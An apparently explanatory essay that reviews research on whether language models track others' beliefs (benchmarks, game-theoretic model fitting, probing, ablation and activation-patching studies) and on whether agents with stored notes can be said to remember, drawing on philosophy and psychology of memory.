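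The models that failed in this way included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which reason at length before answering. Van Duijn and colleagues find it notable that such models did worse than older ones. Llama, however, was worse at predicting Eve's exact guess. Claude was not bad at the game itself. The researchers recorded ten games in which people played Alice and Bob against a model playing Eve, and then had models take Bob's place. The human Bobs misread the hints 11 times, Claude about 13 times and GPT-4o about 17. Two simple programs that compare word meanings numerically misread them 20 times, the maximum, although such programs coordinate very well with each other.

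The 2026 conference version of *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* keeps these conclusions and compares the models' gaps to those of children under five. The comparison fits the mistake about Eve, but it fits newer models' results on other tests less well. GPT-5 almost always avoided much the same mistake on the short stories that test for the curse of knowledge, and de Haan and colleagues found recent reasoning models close to perfect on stories about things like sarcasm and double bluffs.

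### Inferring the reasoning from the choices

Sohail and colleagues tested 2,099 model agents and 251 people on two repeated games and fitted formulas to their choices. Each agent was a separate run of a model from one of four families. One game, about working and shirking, lasts 150 rounds, and a computer program plays the employer. In the formulas for this game, a zero-order player only learns which choices were rewarded, a first-order player tracks the employer, and a second-order player also predicts how the employer will react.

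Suppose a first-order player puts the chance of an inspection at 0.5 and has a learning rate of 0.3. If the employer inspects, the new estimate is 0.5 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.65. A second-order player that has just shirked also expects the employer to become more suspicious, so it adjusts the estimate again.

Each formula gives the probability of every choice. The researchers looked for the settings, such as the learning rate, that made the recorded choices most probable. They then compared how well the formulas predicted choices left out of the fitting.

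The second-order formula fitted GPT-5 best, as it did people. GPT-5 averaged 26.6 a round, roughly what people earned. GPT-4.1 earned 18.5, but when the prompt told it to predict the employer's choice first, it earned 27.8, also level with people. The zero-order formula fitted GPT-4.1 best without this instruction, and the second-order formula fitted it best with the instruction.

The prompt may not have made GPT-4.1 think about the employer's mind. The same prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's earnings from 14.2 to 22.4, although that model's predictions of the employer's choices were worse than chance. Across the groups, players who changed their choice more often earned more, so some of the benefit may come from being harder to exploit, which doesn't require correct beliefs about the opponent. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) similarly warns that choices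 that look strategic may come from rules of thumb triggered by the prompt.

In rock-paper-scissors, the computer opponent used level-zero, level-one or level-two reasoning for 40 rounds at a time. GPT-5 outscored people at every level, and its scores rose with the opponent's level while people's fell slightly. The conditions were not quite equal, since GPT-5 could read the last ten rounds in its input and had no time limit, whereas people had to remember them and choose within three seconds. Still, this is the clearest case so far of a model adapting its behaviour to another player better than people do. The models that failed in Riemer and colleagues' games were much older or smaller than GPT-5.

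Fitting formulas to a model's choices can rule out some explanations of such a result. If GPT-5 had only repeated choices that had gone well, a formula that tracks the opponent should not have predicted its play so much better than one that doesn't. But the comparison only finds the best formula on the list, which may still describe the model poorly. The zero-order formula was the best for GPT-4.1 without the special prompt, yet when the formula played the game itself, it chose to work in 59% of rounds, compared with 5% for GPT-4.1. The best formula for GPT-5 passed this check for how often it chose to work and what it earned, but it changed its choice in 43% of rounds, compared with 53% for GPT-5.

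Different formulas can also fit the same choices equally well. In rock-paper-scissors, a formula in which the player keeps revising its estimate of the opponent's sophistication fitted GPT-5's choices as closely as a simpler formula for reasoning about the opponent. Sohail and colleagues' method selected the simpler one because it can fit fewer patterns of choices. That is a sensible way to choose between descriptions, but GPT-5 may not be computing the simpler formula. Finding out which it computes, if either, would require examining its internal states, which OpenAI does not make available to outside researchers.

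## What happens inside a model that tracks beliefs

A model's answers can usually be explained in several ways. With open-weight models, researchers can look for the computation that produced them. A language model processes text in layers. After each layer, every token has a long list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use and add to. If the model works out where Deniz will look, some of these activations should depend on what he saw.

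### Probing

The simplest way to look for a belief is to train a probe, a small program that takes a model's activations as input. A researcher runs the model on many stories, records the activations, and trains the probe to predict, for example, whether a character's belief is true. If the probe is right about new stories, the activations contain that information. The program that identified the squares of an Othello board from a model's activations was a probe.

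Van Duijn and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Zhu, Zhang and Wang on two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. Probes on the models' activations could identify both what was true in a story and what the main character believed. Van Duijn and colleagues also report that the representation of what is true is fairly stable, while the representation of another person's belief varies with the wording of the prompt, even where the wording shouldn't matter.

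A successful probe is weak evidence about how the model reaches its answer, because the model may contain the information without using it. In that case, changing the information inside the model would not change the answer.

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave models short texts in which Anna believes a cup is blue but it is really red. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a probe of the activations at the colour words identified without error which colour Anna believed and which was real. But changing the part of these activations that controlled answers about Anna's belief also changed answers about the real colour, about 90% as effectively, so the probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model keeps belief and reality apart at those words. The choice between the two colours depended on activations at the end of the question.

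Better evidence comes from changing the activations and seeing whether the answer changes. Zhu and colleagues also did this, and their changes affected the models' answers even on tasks for which they hadn't trained the probe. But the effect of an intervention also needs to be compared with the effect of random changes. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), a direction computed by simple averaging changed the model's answer in 48% of cases, while twenty random directions of the same size each changed it in between 16% and 58% of cases.

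### Damaging a few weights

A cruder intervention is to damage the weights and see what the model can no longer do. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) identified the weights that most affected a model's answers to false-belief stories, excluded any that were also important for ordinary text, and replaced the remaining identified weights with an average value. They changed as little as 0.001% of the weights, or about 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. On Kosinski's tasks, the average score of Llama 3 8B fell from 61.7% to 49.0%, and that of Qwen2.5-7B from 66.9% to 43.4%. Damaging randomly chosen weights had no such effect.

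The same damage also made models worse at repeating a passage word for word and lowered most models' scores on a general knowledge exam, so these weights are not specific to theory of mind. The damage even raised some scores. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 18.5% to 54.5% on the false-belief version of stories like the one about the popcorn.

Wu and colleagues traced the harm to the method that most of these models use to encode the positions of words. Jamba, a model that doesn't use this method, was not harmed. Stevens Institute of Technology, where two of the researchers work, presented the study as showing that models use patterns for tracking word positions to form internal "beliefs". The study suggests that a model needs to track word positions to track beliefs, but it also needs them for most other tasks involving text.

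### Activation patching

Activation patching is more precise, because it changes one part of the computation during a single run and leaves the weights alone. Suppose a model reads that Deniz went home before Marta moved the budget, and answers "Drafts". In another version of the story Deniz watches the move, and the model answers "Final". A researcher can then do the following:

1. Run the model on the second story and save its activations.
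2. Run it on the first story again, but at one chosen place replace the activations with the saved ones.
3. Let the model finish the computation as usual.
4. See whether the answer has moved from "Drafts" towards "Final".

If changing the activations at one place in the model changes its answer, that place carries information that affects the answer. Repeating this test at many places maps where the relevant information is. The places may be whole layers at a given token or single attention heads, the small units that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones.

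One patched head will rarely reverse an answer by itself, so it helps to measure smaller effects. Sahin and colleagues used a mediation score based on logits, the raw scores that a model gives to each possible next token before turning them into probabilities:

score = [L′(h) − L′(c)] − [L(h) − L(c)]

Here c is the correct answer to the story being run, and h is the answer the researchers' hypothesis predicts after the patch. L is a logit in the normal run, and L′ is the same logit in the patched run. Suppose the logits for "Drafts" (c) and "Final" (h) are 9 and 5 in the normal run, and 7.5 and 6 in the patched run. The score is (6 − 7.5) − (5 − 9) = 2.5. The model still answers "Drafts", but the odds of "Final" against "Drafts" have risen by a factor of e^2.5, or about 12. A patch that raised both logits by the same amount would score zero.

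### Three lookbacks

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, used patching to work out a whole procedure by which a model tracks beliefs. In one of their stories, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to answer a question about what one of them believes a container holds. The prompt also specifies that people have beliefs only about what they did or could observe, and that the answer is "unknown" if someone has no belief about a container.

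"Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs" reports that the model it studied relies on a mechanism called a lookback. One copy of a mark stays with a piece of information in the story, and another copy reaches a later token. Attention then matches the two copies to fetch the information, much as a cloakroom attendant uses a numbered ticket to find a coat.

If the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, Llama 3 70B proceeds roughly as follows:

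1. Bob, the bottle and the beer each get a mark meaning "first of its kind", and Carla, the cup and the coffee get one meaning "second". These marks don't depend on the particular names or drinks.
2. Copies of the marks for Carla and the cup join the activations at the word "coffee", in about layers 33 to 38. They serve as its address.
3. When the question arrives, copies of the same two marks reach the final token. Attention matches them to the address and fetches the mark for "second drink". This is the *binding lookback*.
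4. From layer 34 to layer 52, the final token has the mark for "second drink" but not yet the word. Between layers 52 and 56, attention matches this mark to the one at "coffee" and fetches the word. This is the *answer lookback*.

The detour makes sense because the model processes the story before the question. It can't prepare an answer to every possible question, but it can label the drinks so that any of them is easy to find.

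So far the model has only kept track of who filled what. The task involves beliefs more clearly when the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions. Bob then knows about the coffee, so the answer to what he believes the cup contains should change from "unknown" to "coffee". Prakash and colleagues found that the model makes this change using a *visibility lookback*. The model gives the sentence about who can see whom its own mark, and later tokens use a copy of that mark to fetch information about the person observed.

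The researchers located the lookback with three patches between a story in which one character can see the other and a story in which that character can't. Patching the visibility sentence changed the answer only in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question changed it only after layer 31. Between those ranges, neither patch changed the answer alone, but patching both did. We would expect this if the two copies of the mark have to match, since replacing only one leaves a mismatch. The researchers think the lookback fetches the observed character's mark, but say they can't be sure from stories with only two characters.

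### A patch that gives a third answer

When a patch changes the model's answer from one story's solution to the other's, it shows that the patched activations contained something relevant, but not what, and it might have been the answer itself. Prakash and colleagues therefore designed a pair of stories in which different hypotheses about the contents predict different answers.

In the original story, Bob fills his bottle with beer, then Carla fills her cup with coffee, and the model is asked about Carla's cup. The second story uses different drinks and reverses the order, so Carla fills her cup with tea before Bob fills his bottle. The answer for this story is "tea", the first drink. The researchers copied the activations at the final token from the second story into the original.

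| What the copied activations contain | Answer after the patch |
|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the answer | Coffee |
| The word "tea" | Tea |
| A mark for "first drink" | Beer |

With a patch anywhere in layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer". With a patch after layer 56, it answered "tea".

"Beer" is not the correct answer for either story, and the tea story doesn't mention it, so the patch can't have carried over the other story's answer. The patch probably didn't just disrupt the model either, because disruption wouldn't reliably produce this word. The model must have taken something like "first drink" from one story and looked it up in the other. The researchers had used their account of the lookback to predict both this result and the switch to "tea" once the word itself has arrived.

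The original story contains only two drinks, so a patch that merely ruled out coffee would also produce the answer "beer". The researchers partly addressed this problem by testing Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on stories with three characters, three containers and three drinks, where ruling out one drink leaves two, and they found the same binding and answer lookbacks.

Steele and colleagues asked a model a neutral question about the colour of Anna's cup, which was red but which Anna believed was blue. The model answered red. They then took activations from a sentence about someone's belief concerning another object, in another colour, and inserted part of them at the end of the question. The model's answer changed to blue in every case, never to the colour from the other sentence. The inserted part evidently encoded something like "use the believed value" rather than a specific colour.

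### Heads shared with photographs and Python

These experiments show that models can look up what someone believes. In November 2026, Sahin and colleagues asked whether models do this with a mechanism used only for beliefs. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 1,920 attention heads, and compared three kinds of task with the same structure.

| Task | The old version is correct | The new version is correct |
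|---|---|---|
| Belief | Alice sees a taco truck on Elm Avenue and drives off, and then Bob moves it to Juniper Lane | Alice watches Bob move the truck before she leaves |
| Photograph | Someone photographs the truck before Bob moves it | Someone photographs the truck after Bob moves it |
| Python | `b = a.copy()`, and then an item in list `a` changes | `b = a`, and then an item in list `a` changes |

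The questions are where Alice would go to find the truck, where the truck is in the photograph, and which item is in `b`. In Python, `a.copy()` makes a separate list that keeps the old item, while `b = a` only gives the same list a second name.

To separate a signal that a representation is outdated from the answer itself, the researchers paired stories that differ in only one of the two. Suppose Alice misses the truck's move from Elm to Juniper in one story, and sees it move from Juniper to Elm in the other. The answer is Elm both times, but only the first belief is outdated. If an attention head carries the "outdated" signal, patching it from the first story into the second should push the answer towards Juniper, even though Juniper is not the correct answer to either story.

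Some heads, mostly in layers 29 to 35, mattered when the status of the belief changed but the answer didn't. A largely different group, mostly in layers 36 to 46, mattered when the answer changed but the status didn't. In the belief stories, the two groups shared only five heads. When both things changed at once, the heads' scores were almost exactly the sums of their scores in the two separate experiments (r = .98). So the first group detects that a representation differs from the current state of the world, and the second retrieves the answer. Gemma-2-27B showed the same division.

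The heads in the first group were much the same in all three tasks. Across all 1,920 heads, the scores for beliefs correlated at .867 with those for Python and at .763 with those for photographs. To check that the heads also carry the same signal, the researchers chose 22 of them and computed, for each task, the average difference between their outputs for outdated and up-to-date representations. They then pushed the heads' outputs in these directions while the model worked on belief stories. Directions from beliefs shifted the preference between the two answers by 20.9 logits more than random directions did, directions from photographs by 23.2, and directions from Python by 15.6.

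The table compares these transfers with the effect of directions taken from the same task.

| Tested on | Directions from beliefs | Directions from photographs | Directions from Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photographs | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Python | 36% | 39% | 100% |

The signal is therefore largely, but not completely, shared. Directions from photographs work at least as well on beliefs as directions from beliefs do, but directions from beliefs produce only about a third of the effect on Python.

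In the stories, the outdated location always comes first, so the heads might only lead the model to use whichever location is mentioned first. The Python tests kept the answer in the same position while changing whether the list was a copy. Patching the heads had nearly the same effect as before.

How the signal reaches the second group of heads is less clear. Sahin and colleagues changed the activations just before these heads, and the heads' attention moved from one location to the other, as expected, but the effect on the answers was uneven. Adding the "outdated" signal to stories in which Alice's belief is true lowered accuracy from 92.9% to 64.4%, while a random change of the same size lowered it to 85.8%. Removing the signal from false-belief stories left accuracy at 94.2%, about the same as after a random change. The removal also shifted the model's preference, but rarely far enough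 to change the answer.

### Whether the mechanism has to be specific to minds

The results count against rote recall. If the model had memorised the answers to stories like Sally's, we would not expect the same heads to handle lists in Python. These heads help fetch a fact from the context rather than retrieve a stored answer. Sahin and colleagues concede that the model may still follow a template, but it would have to be abstract enough to cover a driver, a photograph and a list. Such a template might be "If this was made before the change, use the old value". One can reasonably doubt that following this rule amounts to a theory of mind.

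The case against is that a belief, unlike a photograph, combines with what a person wants and leads them to act. Someone who understands what Deniz believes expects him to open the wrong folder, be puzzled, and perhaps ask Marta about it. The model could predict where he will look by treating him as a sort of snapshot of the shared drive taken on Friday, without representing how his belief and his wants lead him to act. Tiehen requires a causal model of how beliefs and wants produce action, as do Muchovej and colleagues, and none of the patching experiments looked for one.

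An ability can be about minds even if it relies on parts that aren't specific to minds. A radiologist examines an X-ray with the same eyes she uses to read the newspaper, but her skill is still medical because of what she looks for and what she concludes. If people track beliefs partly with general abilities such as memory and attention, it would be odd to disqualify a model for doing the same.

The general mechanism is not enough by itself. Steele and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-3B uses one mechanism to select among what is true, what someone believes, what a painting shows, what was true yesterday and what might have been. They trained an intervention on hypothetical statements and applied it unchanged to the other kinds. On a scale where 0 is a random intervention and 1 is full control, the transferred intervention scored 0.73 in Qwen2.5-3B and 0.71 and 0.89 in two other small models.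 Belief had no special status among these contexts. But in their other paper, Qwen2.5-3B was unreliable when it had to infer what Carol thinks from which person she saw painting a cup. It did much better when the painter she saw came last in the text. Three models with about 7 billion parameters solved this task regardless of the order.

So a model can be able to look up a believed value and still be poor at working out what the person believes. Marta's agent also has to infer Deniz's belief from events and predict what he will do from that belief. If any part of the model is specific to minds, it is more likely to be used for these two steps than for the lookup between them.

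The visibility lookback may be the step from seeing to believing, though it might work equally well for a camera. Patching between "Bob can observe Carla's actions" and "the camera can record Carla's actions" would test this. To test the step from belief to action, one could patch the heads that detect an outdated representation, then ask the model where Deniz will look, whether he will be surprised, and whether Marta ought to tell him. If a single patch changed all three answers in the right way, it would be good evidence for the shared inner state that Whiten proposed as the mark of mind-reading.

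### The false-photograph control in brain research

Psychologists have had the same dispute about people. As *Social cognitive impairment and autism* explains, some hold that people have an innate system dedicated to understanding mental states. Others think children come to understand false beliefs as general abilities such as working memory and self-control improve.

Researchers have used outdated photographs to help test this. Deborah Zaitchik designed the task for children in 1990, and it was later adapted for adults in brain scanners. In a story quoted in *Left inferior-parietal lobe activity in perspective tasks*, Julia sees an ice cream van drive to the lake but doesn't see it turn off to the town hall, and the reader is asked where she will look for it. In the control story, she photographs the van by a pond, and it moves to the market place while the picture is being developed. Both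 stories require the reader to set aside the van's present location, but only the first requires thinking about what someone believes. *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking* lists 15 studies that made this kind of comparison.

The review *Intracranial Recordings in Epilepsy* reports that the temporoparietal junction (above and behind the ear) and an area in the upper middle part of the frontal lobes consistently respond more to the belief stories. *Taking common ground into account* reports much the same result, with the junction active on both sides of the brain.

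People therefore seem to do something extra when a story is about a belief, whereas Sahin and colleagues found no such extra in Qwen. The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because the methods differ. Scanner studies subtract the activity for photographs from the activity for beliefs, which removes anything the two tasks share, so people may well have general machinery that these studies miss. Correlating the heads' scores emphasises what the tasks share, so Qwen may have heads for beliefs that this method misses. The correlation of .763 means that the scores for photographs account for only about 58% of the variation in the scores for beliefs, though the rest could also come from differences in wording. A fairer comparison would look for heads that matter more in belief stories than in matched photograph stories, and then test them on new stories.

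The human evidence is also open to interpretation. *Systematic Comparison of Brain Imaging Meta-Analyses of ToM with vPT* notes that tasks involving memory, attention and language activate the temporoparietal junction too. It cites Josef Perner and Susan Leekam's view that one part of the left junction responds to differences in perspective.

Photographs are not a perfect control either, because an old photograph correctly shows where the van was, while Julia is mistaken about where it is now. A signpost that still points to the van's old location would be a closer match, since it misrepresents the present. The Python task has the same problem, because a copied list isn't wrong when it differs from the original. In a further experiment, the outputs of the heads that Sahin and colleagues studied depended on whether a list was a copy, even when the item in question had never changed. The heads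 may therefore detect that there is a separate version to consult, rather than that anyone is mistaken. This could be an advantage for tracking beliefs, since most of what Deniz believes about the shared drive is true.

### Few models, short stories and two possible answers

Prakash and colleagues tested 15 models on their stories, and only three scored above 80% both with and without the sentences about who could see whom. They analysed those three, using 80 pairs of stories that the model answered correctly, so their account describes how some models succeed but doesn't explain why others fail. Sahin and colleagues studied two models and ran the experiments with photograph and Python directions on only one.

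None of these models is close to the strongest ones of late 2026, whose developers don't release the weights. The models in the patching experiments also answer in a word or two, while many newer models write out their reasoning first. Such a model might write "Deniz hasn't seen the new folder" and then use that sentence, in which case some of the tracking would take place in its own text.

The stories are simple and regular, and those about Bob and Carla come with instructions on how beliefs work. Prakash and colleagues could repeat only some of their experiments on BigToM, a published set of more natural stories. Llama 3 70B seemed to use the same kind of lookback in similar layers, but the marks occupied different parts of the activations. The model may implement one general method separately for different kinds of text. Nobody has yet reported patching these heads on the more varied stories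 that ExploreToM generates.

Most of the experiments also offer only two possible answers. Sahin and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to distinguish a true pointer, which could select any of several stored values, from a simple push towards the older of two values. Adding characters makes the task harder. With three characters and statements about who could see whom, none of the three models Prakash and colleagues analysed was consistently right, so there was no reliable success to explain.

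The longer story about Marta's budget, in which Deniz opens the file in Final before Marta moves it again, would be a better test. A signal that encodes only "use the old version" would fit both Drafts and Final, so the model has to select the place where Deniz last saw the file to answer correctly. Patching could show whether it does so with the same heads.

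## What it takes to remember something

Marta's agent also left bullet points out of the note to Deniz, five weeks after she said she can't stand them. Most people would say the agent remembered. Whether they are right depends on what remembering requires and which kind of memory they mean.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* (2017) divides memory into the usual kinds. Episodic memory is memory of particular events in one's own past, such as giving a talk in Budapest. Semantic memory is memory of facts, such as that Budapest is the capital of Hungary. Procedural memory is what people use when they ride a bicycle, and they may be unable to put any of it into words. Working memory keeps a few items in mind while someone uses them, such as the digits of a phone number.

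A memory about one's own past can be semantic rather than episodic. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, someone remembers having visited the CN Tower as a child, but only because their parents later told them about it. This is semantic memory, like remembering that a colleague once gave a talk in Rome.

The agent's file contains the note "Marta prefers plain sentences, no bullet points". Because the file has no record of the conversation in which she said this, the agent remembers at most a fact about her. Since most theories of remembering are about events, suppose that the file contains a fuller note: "3 March, budget planning: Marta said she can't stand bullet points."

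### An experience, a representation and a trace

In 1966 the philosophers C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher proposed the causal theory of memory, which most later theories either develop or attack. According to Michaelian and Robins, in *Beyond the causal theory?*, it holds that a person remembers a past event if and only if:

1. The person now represents the event.
2. The person experienced the event when it took place.
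3. The experience helped to cause the present representation, through a memory trace.

A memory trace is a state that an experience leaves in a person and that is still active during recall. Michaelian and Robins use a series of stories about a man called Roger to show why the theory needs memory traces. Roger goes to a magic show and later loses all memory of it in an accident.

In one story, the accident also makes Roger invent tales about his past, and one of them happens to match the show in every detail. He accurately represents an event he experienced, but he isn't remembering it, because the show played no part in producing the tale. This is why the theory requires a causal link.

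In another story, Roger described the show to his friend Lane before the accident, and Lane tells him about it afterwards. Here the show helps cause what Roger says, but only through Lane. Philosophers call this relearning. Martin and Deutscher did not count it as remembering, because they required the causal link to run through a state that survived in Roger himself.

Even a surviving state may not be enough. Suppose a hypnotist at the show left Roger so suggestible that he later accepts whatever Lane tells him about it. The suggestibility is a lasting effect of the show and helps produce his account, but it contains no information about what happened on stage. So the trace also has to supply the content of the memory. Martin and Deutscher thought it did this by sharing the structure of the experience, as the groove of a record shares the structure of the music. Deutscher (2017), in *Memory*,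 proposes the same idea, though Michaelian and Robins think the theory doesn't need it.

The theory doesn't require people to know that they are remembering. Martin and Deutscher describe a painter who paints what he takes to be an imaginary scene, although it exactly matches one that he saw as a child. They count this as remembering.

### Relearning from a diary

Suppose a woman reads in her old diary about a picnic she had forgotten. Michaelian (2016) points out in *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* that the entry might enable her to remember the picnic, or she might merely repeat what it says. On the causal theory, she remembers the picnic only if a memory trace from it helps cause her present thought of it. She may remember the picnic after reading a long entry or merely repeat a short one, so the amount of help she gets doesn't determine whether she remembers.

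The store holds all that remains of the conversation in which Marta mentioned bullet points, so a note can't revive some other memory of it in her agent. Either the note itself is the memory trace, or the agent relearns her preference every time it opens the file.

Many philosophers think that relearning is never remembering. Sarah Robins, quoted in Álvarez's *Remembering and relearning*, compares remembering to a perfect exam by a student who studied, and relearning to one by a student with a notecard up a sleeve. Álvarez objects that little besides intuition supports this strict separation, and that several recent theories of memory don't imply it.

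One of these theories keeps the memory trace but spreads it across connections that many events share, instead of giving each event a separate record. The brain strengthens connections between features that tend to occur together, so a single pattern linking colleagues, talks, coffee and dinner may help someone recall both a conference and a summer school. Many neural networks store information in a similar way. But if every trace comes from many events, it is hard to say which experience a given memory came from, and hearing about an event could shape the pattern just as attending it could. A defender can reply that recall still produces a distinct representation of one event. This explains how we can think about one event at a time, but it doesn't seem to show that the memory came from experiencing the event rather than from hearing about it.

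### Remembering as a kind of imagining

Michaelian argues that remembering an event doesn't require any trace of it. On his simulation theory, to remember an event is to imagine it as part of one's own past, using a system that works properly, meaning roughly that it tends to produce accurate results. The system may draw on traces of the event, but it can also use traces of other events and things other people have said.

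Part of the evidence is that people add to what they experienced when they remember it. After looking at part of a scene, for example, they often remember bits of it that lay outside their field of view. A causal theorist can allow such additions, but then has to say how much of a memory must come from the original experience. It is not obvious why a tiny preserved fragment should make the difference between remembering and not remembering.

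Other evidence links memory to thinking about the future. Andonovski, Sutton and McCarroll describe K.C., a man with severe brain damage from a traffic accident, in *Eliminating episodic memory?*. He couldn't recollect any event from his past or imagine events in his future. Brain scans also show that remembering and imagining use many of the same areas. If one system does both, it must be able to construct an event without a trace of it, because future events haven't left any. But this doesn't show that we should call it remembering when the system constructs a past event without a trace.

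In *Remembering the Personal Past*, McCarroll (2020) raises two objections to Michaelian's theory. The first is that it leaves almost no room for forgetting. People can usually find out about their past from photographs or friends, so in principle they could always construct an accurate representation of it, which the theory would count as remembering. The second is that the theory allows people to remember things they never experienced. Salvador Dalí claimed to remember his time in the womb, and the theory has trouble explaining why he couldn't have. In a later paper, *Radicalizing simulationism*, Michaelian argues that his theory can explain why adults don't remember their early childhood, but concedes that it can't rule out remembering some events from before one's birth.

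The objection about forgetting also applies to agents. Suppose Marta empties the store and then tells the agent again what she said on 3 March. If the agent later brings up the March conversation, a simulation theorist may have to say the agent remembers it, even though nothing from that conversation survived in the system. Most people would say the agent knows about the conversation because Marta has just told it.

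Michaelian at first tried to exclude such cases by requiring people to contribute some content of their own. Under that requirement, a woman who only repeats her diary is not remembering. McCarroll objected that she could store what she had read and contribute it later. According to Álvarez, Michaelian has since dropped the requirement because he had added it only to fit people's intuitions. Álvarez concludes that simulation theorists should accept some relearning as remembering. One of his examples is an adult who recalls an event from when they were three, but only learned about it from their parents and has forgotten being told.

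### Awareness of remembering

The psychologist Endel Tulving introduced the term "episodic memory" in 1972 and first defined it by its content, as memory of what happened, where and when. But someone can know all three about an event without remembering it, as the visitor to the CN Tower might. Tulving later emphasized autonoetic ("self-knowing") awareness, his term for people's awareness of experiencing an event again as part of their own past. *Distinct mechanisms and functions of episodic memory* reports a strong version of this view from the psychologist Stan Klein, who thinks that the same content is episodic when this awareness accompanies it and semantic when it doesn't. On Klein's view, the painter who takes his memory for an invention would have no episodic memory of the scene.

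It is hard to see how anyone could show that a language model meets this requirement. A model can write "I remember you telling me that", but it learned from a great deal of text by people who do remember things, so we would expect such sentences whether or not it is aware of anything.

In *Memory GAPS*, Chauvet (2024) gave a small model, Mistral 7B, one of Tulving's own experiments. The model received a list of 48 words and then had to say whether certain words were on it. It made no mistakes when the list and the question were in the same prompt. When the questions came later in the conversation, it said yes to 46% of the listed words and to between 41% and 50% of the others, so it couldn't tell them apart. Tulving's human participants said yes to 71% of the listed words after a delay, and to between 15% and 20% of the others. The best models of 2026 would presumably do much better than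 Mistral. But Chauvet's "Tulving Test" measures only whether the answers are correct, so even a perfect score would not be evidence of awareness.

*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) proposes a standard easier to test: whether an agent recalls earlier states over a long task, updates them and notices contradictions. It adds that current agents tend to lack memory tied to a self across long sessions. An agent could have such a memory, in that it kept a consistent record of its own commitments, without being aware of remembering anything.

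### What, where and when

Researchers who study animals face the same difficulty, because an animal can't describe what recall is like. In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson avoided this problem by returning to Tulving's earlier definition. They studied scrub jays, which hide food and come back for it later. *Episodic Memory in Animals* (Boyle and Brown, 2024) explains that the experimenters varied which hiding places the jays could reach and when. Where the birds searched depended on what they had hidden, where and how long ago. Later experiments showed that jays also take into account how fast each food spoils and which other birds were watching.

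Many researchers call this "episodic-like" memory, to avoid claiming that the jays relive anything. A jay may also have stored only the facts it would need later, so other experimenters have tested animals unexpectedly on details they had no reason to note at the time. Pigeons, dogs, rats and dolphins have all passed such tests, which suggests that they remember more of an event than the task requires.

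Boyle and Brown describe two ways to answer a sceptic who insists on awareness. The first is to deny that episodic memory needs it, since Tulving gave conflicting accounts of what this awareness was and little evidence that it was necessary. The second is to break reliving into parts, such as representing an event's spatial layout and the order in which things happened, and look for each part separately.

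These replies are reasonable for jays but much less helpful for language model agents. A jay has to keep what, where and when together in its brain, whereas a programmer can give an agent all three by adding a date and a heading to every note, so we would learn little about an agent from its passing the test. Many agents might still fail it. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of how agents store information, developers often call their logs "episodic" after Tulving, but a typical log doesn't record where the text came from or when.

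Boyle and Blomkvist, in *Elements of Episodic Memory*, recommend the term "event memory" for AI systems that combine several details of a past event, partly to keep usage consistent across fields. AI researchers use "episodic memory" freely, while animal researchers hesitate to apply it even to jays, so a reader might conclude that machines have a more human kind of memory than jays do.

### Five properties of a useful memory

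Pink, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Episodic Memory is the Missing Piece for Long-Term LLM Agents*, start from what an agent needs in order to do its job. One of their examples is an agent that helps to develop Linux, a project with over 40 million lines of code and decades of discussion. They think such an agent needs a memory with five properties:

1. It lasts, however much text the agent has processed since.
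2. The agent can use it explicitly, by answering questions about it and reasoning with it.
3. The agent can acquire it from a single exposure.
4. It is about a specific instance, such as one failed test and not failed tests in general.
5. It includes the context, such as when, where and why the event happened.

The table combines their ratings of human memory with their ratings of methods for language models. Fine-tuning means further training of the weights.

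| Kind of memory or method | Lasts | Explicit | One exposure | Specific instance | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodic memory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Semantic memory | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Procedural memory | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Working memory | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Text in the context window | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Text retrieved from a store | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | No |
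| Efficient fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

By these ratings, the context window is like working memory and fine-tuning is like semantic memory, but none of the methods has all the properties of episodic memory. External stores rate low because of what developers usually put in them, and a better note can supply the missing properties. The dated note about Marta has all five. It will last until someone deletes it, the agent can answer questions about it, it came from a single remark, and it records both what she said and the occasion.

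None of the five properties concerns how the note came to be there. A dated note about a conversation that never took place could have all five, so an agent could meet every requirement and still not remember anything in Martin and Deutscher's sense. This isn't a fault in a list of engineering requirements.

### A fact, a sentence and a note

The accounts differ most clearly when applied to particular cases. In the table, "reliable" means the agent's statements about its past tend to be accurate.

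| What the agent uses | Causal theory | Simulation theory | What, where and when | Five properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fact it learned in training | Not as an event, perhaps as a fact | No | No | Two |
| A sentence from earlier in the conversation | Yes, if the text or the cache is a trace | Yes, if reliable | Yes, though "when" may only be the order | Four |
| Its own dated note | Yes, if the store is part of the agent | Yes, if reliable | Yes | Five |
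| Another agent's dated note about a conversation with Marta | No | No | Yes | Five |
| Marta's dated note about her conversation with this agent | No, this is relearning | Yes, if reliable | Yes | Five |

Tulving's requirement has no column because every row would have the same answer, that nobody has shown the agent is aware of remembering. The "yes" answers under the causal theory assume that processing Marta's message counts as experiencing her remark. Anyone who thinks experience has to be conscious may reject that assumption.

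When a model states that Budapest is the capital of Hungary, it doesn't represent any event in its past. It can describe the fall of the Berlin Wall, but only from reports it has processed. Some causal theorists, such as Sven Bernecker, also count retaining facts as memory, and on that view the weights might contain a trace of what the model read. That trace would be spread out, because countless texts have adjusted the same weights. In everyday terms the model *knows* where Budapest is, and it seems to matter little whether it also remembers.

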